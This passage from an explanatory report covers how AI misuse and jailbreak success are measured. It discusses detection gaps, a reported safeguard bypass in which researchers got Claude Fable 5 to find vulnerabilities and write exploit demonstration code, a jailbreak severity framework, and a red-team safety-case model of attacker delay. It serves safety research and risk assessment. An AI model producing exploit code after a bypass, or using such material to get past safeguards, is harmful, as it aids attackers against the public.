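Companies find misuse largely through their own detectors and monitors, so their records leave out the most successful attackers, whom these systems miss. We can't estimate the total number of successful attacks from the published number without knowing what share monitoring finds. Ten known cases imply about 50 successful attacks if monitoring finds one in five, but about 500 if it finds one in 50.

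Companies also choose which cases to publish and may leave some out to protect an investigation or avoid teaching others the attack method. Unskilled attackers are probably overrepresented because they are easier to catch.

The number of attempted attacks, which is the denominator of any success rate, is just as uncertain. Most refused requests come from people who meant no harm, while some attackers give up before doing anything suspicious. Suppose a system refuses 500 requests, ten of which were real attacks, and five other attacks succeed. The true success rate is 5 out of 15, or 33%. If the company discovers only one of the successes and counts every refusal as a failed attack, it calculates 1 out of 501, or 0.2%.

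A controlled test avoids this problem because the testers know which requests were attacks and can check every answer. Field records are better for learning which methods people use and how long they go unnoticed.

### The bypass that preceded Fable 5's suspension

A recorded bypass led the US government to impose export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

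Anthropic confirms that a safeguard bypass played a part in the order. The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Whether this was a serious failure is disputed. Anthropic describes the bypass as minor because it allowed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, took a similar view. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she calls the government's response "way out of line" with the report and says the researchers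 had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so her opinion is not completely independent of the company.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, so the repair took less than three weeks, under unusual pressure. The 99% figure covers the technique in the report, not revised versions of it. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

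### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about how much the bypass helped an attacker, which the industry had no agreed way to measure. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale mentioned earlier, with five levels from informational to critical. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, later released a similar framework. That framework has four scores, each from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

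| Factor | A score of zero | A score of three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

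The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other factors can raise or lower the rating.

The last factor, ease of discovery, accounts for testing privilege, which most attack success rates ignore. A jailbreak that testers could find only with privileged accounts would score low. If somebody then posted the finished jailbreak online, the score would rise to three, although neither the jailbreak nor the model had changed. A rating is therefore valid only for a particular date.

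A jailbreak's capability score also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it just before then would have rated highly if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is right, that bypass would also score zero for capability gain and get the lowest rating.

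The Forum's framework is a first version that so far covers only cyber jailbreaks, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. Business Standard reports that the framework is open to public comment until 21 December 2026 and that the Forum will test it against different jailbreaks. A severity rating doesn't account for how many people would attempt an attack, which a developer needs to know to estimate the overall risk.

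### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could make such an estimate. Their paper sets out a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The safety case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer asks a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how many each member obtains over time. Testers keep their accounts so that bans don't interrupt their search for jailbreaks, but the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to replace the account to their total. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the testers cannot use. If a tester worked for 30 hours and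 would have lost 12 accounts, each taking five hours to replace, the developer would record 90 hours.

The model then treats safeguards as a delay. Let Q be the number of requests that an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) the extra time needed to get answers to r requests with them. If p is the chance of success after a given amount of time, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

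An attacker with safeguards in the way eventually reaches the same chance of success, but later. For each situation, the expected harm per year is

risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a success and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The developer calculates this risk with the assistant available and subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

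Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year, and each attempt needs answers to 100 requests and then has a 10% chance of success. Getting the answers takes 20 days without safeguards and 60 days with them. Half the attackers would continue for 20 days, but only a tenth would continue for 60. Expected successes are therefore 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 a year without safeguards and 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 with them. The safeguards reduce successes because more attackers give up, although anyone who continues for 60 days still gets all 100 answers.

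A shared universal jailbreak could reduce the 40-day delay almost to zero, so the estimate also depends on how fast the developer responds. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of such a jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a developer who acted within one month would have time to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They assume the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt an attack, which may be optimistic if the jailbreak attracts attention. They also acknowledge that the argument fails for attacks that take only days or need only a few requests, which may include many cyberattacks.

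Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant also lets a developer show that its product adds little risk when a rival's model already provides the same help, even though the public is no safer.

Most of the inputs are guesses. Red-team hours can be measured, but nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack in a given year or how long they will keep trying. If the example assumed 2 or 200 attempts instead of 20, the expected number of successes with safeguards would be 0.02 or 2 a year. Precise formulas could make such numbers look more reliable than they are.

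Clymer and colleagues concede that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. A developer that decides to release a product has to make some judgement about these quantities anyway, and writing that judgement down lets others challenge it. The developer can also choose cautious values, although too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

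The model's estimate that safeguards cut successes by four-fifths depends on how long attackers persist. If 40% of attackers, rather than 10%, would continue for 60 days, the same safeguards would cut successes by only a fifth. Errors in the number of attempts or the damage per success do not affect the estimate, because both multiply the risk with and without safeguards. The model is therefore most useful for comparing safeguards or finding out which assumption matters most. A safety case has to show that risk stays below an absolute threshold, so it also needs a credible estimate of how many attackers there are.
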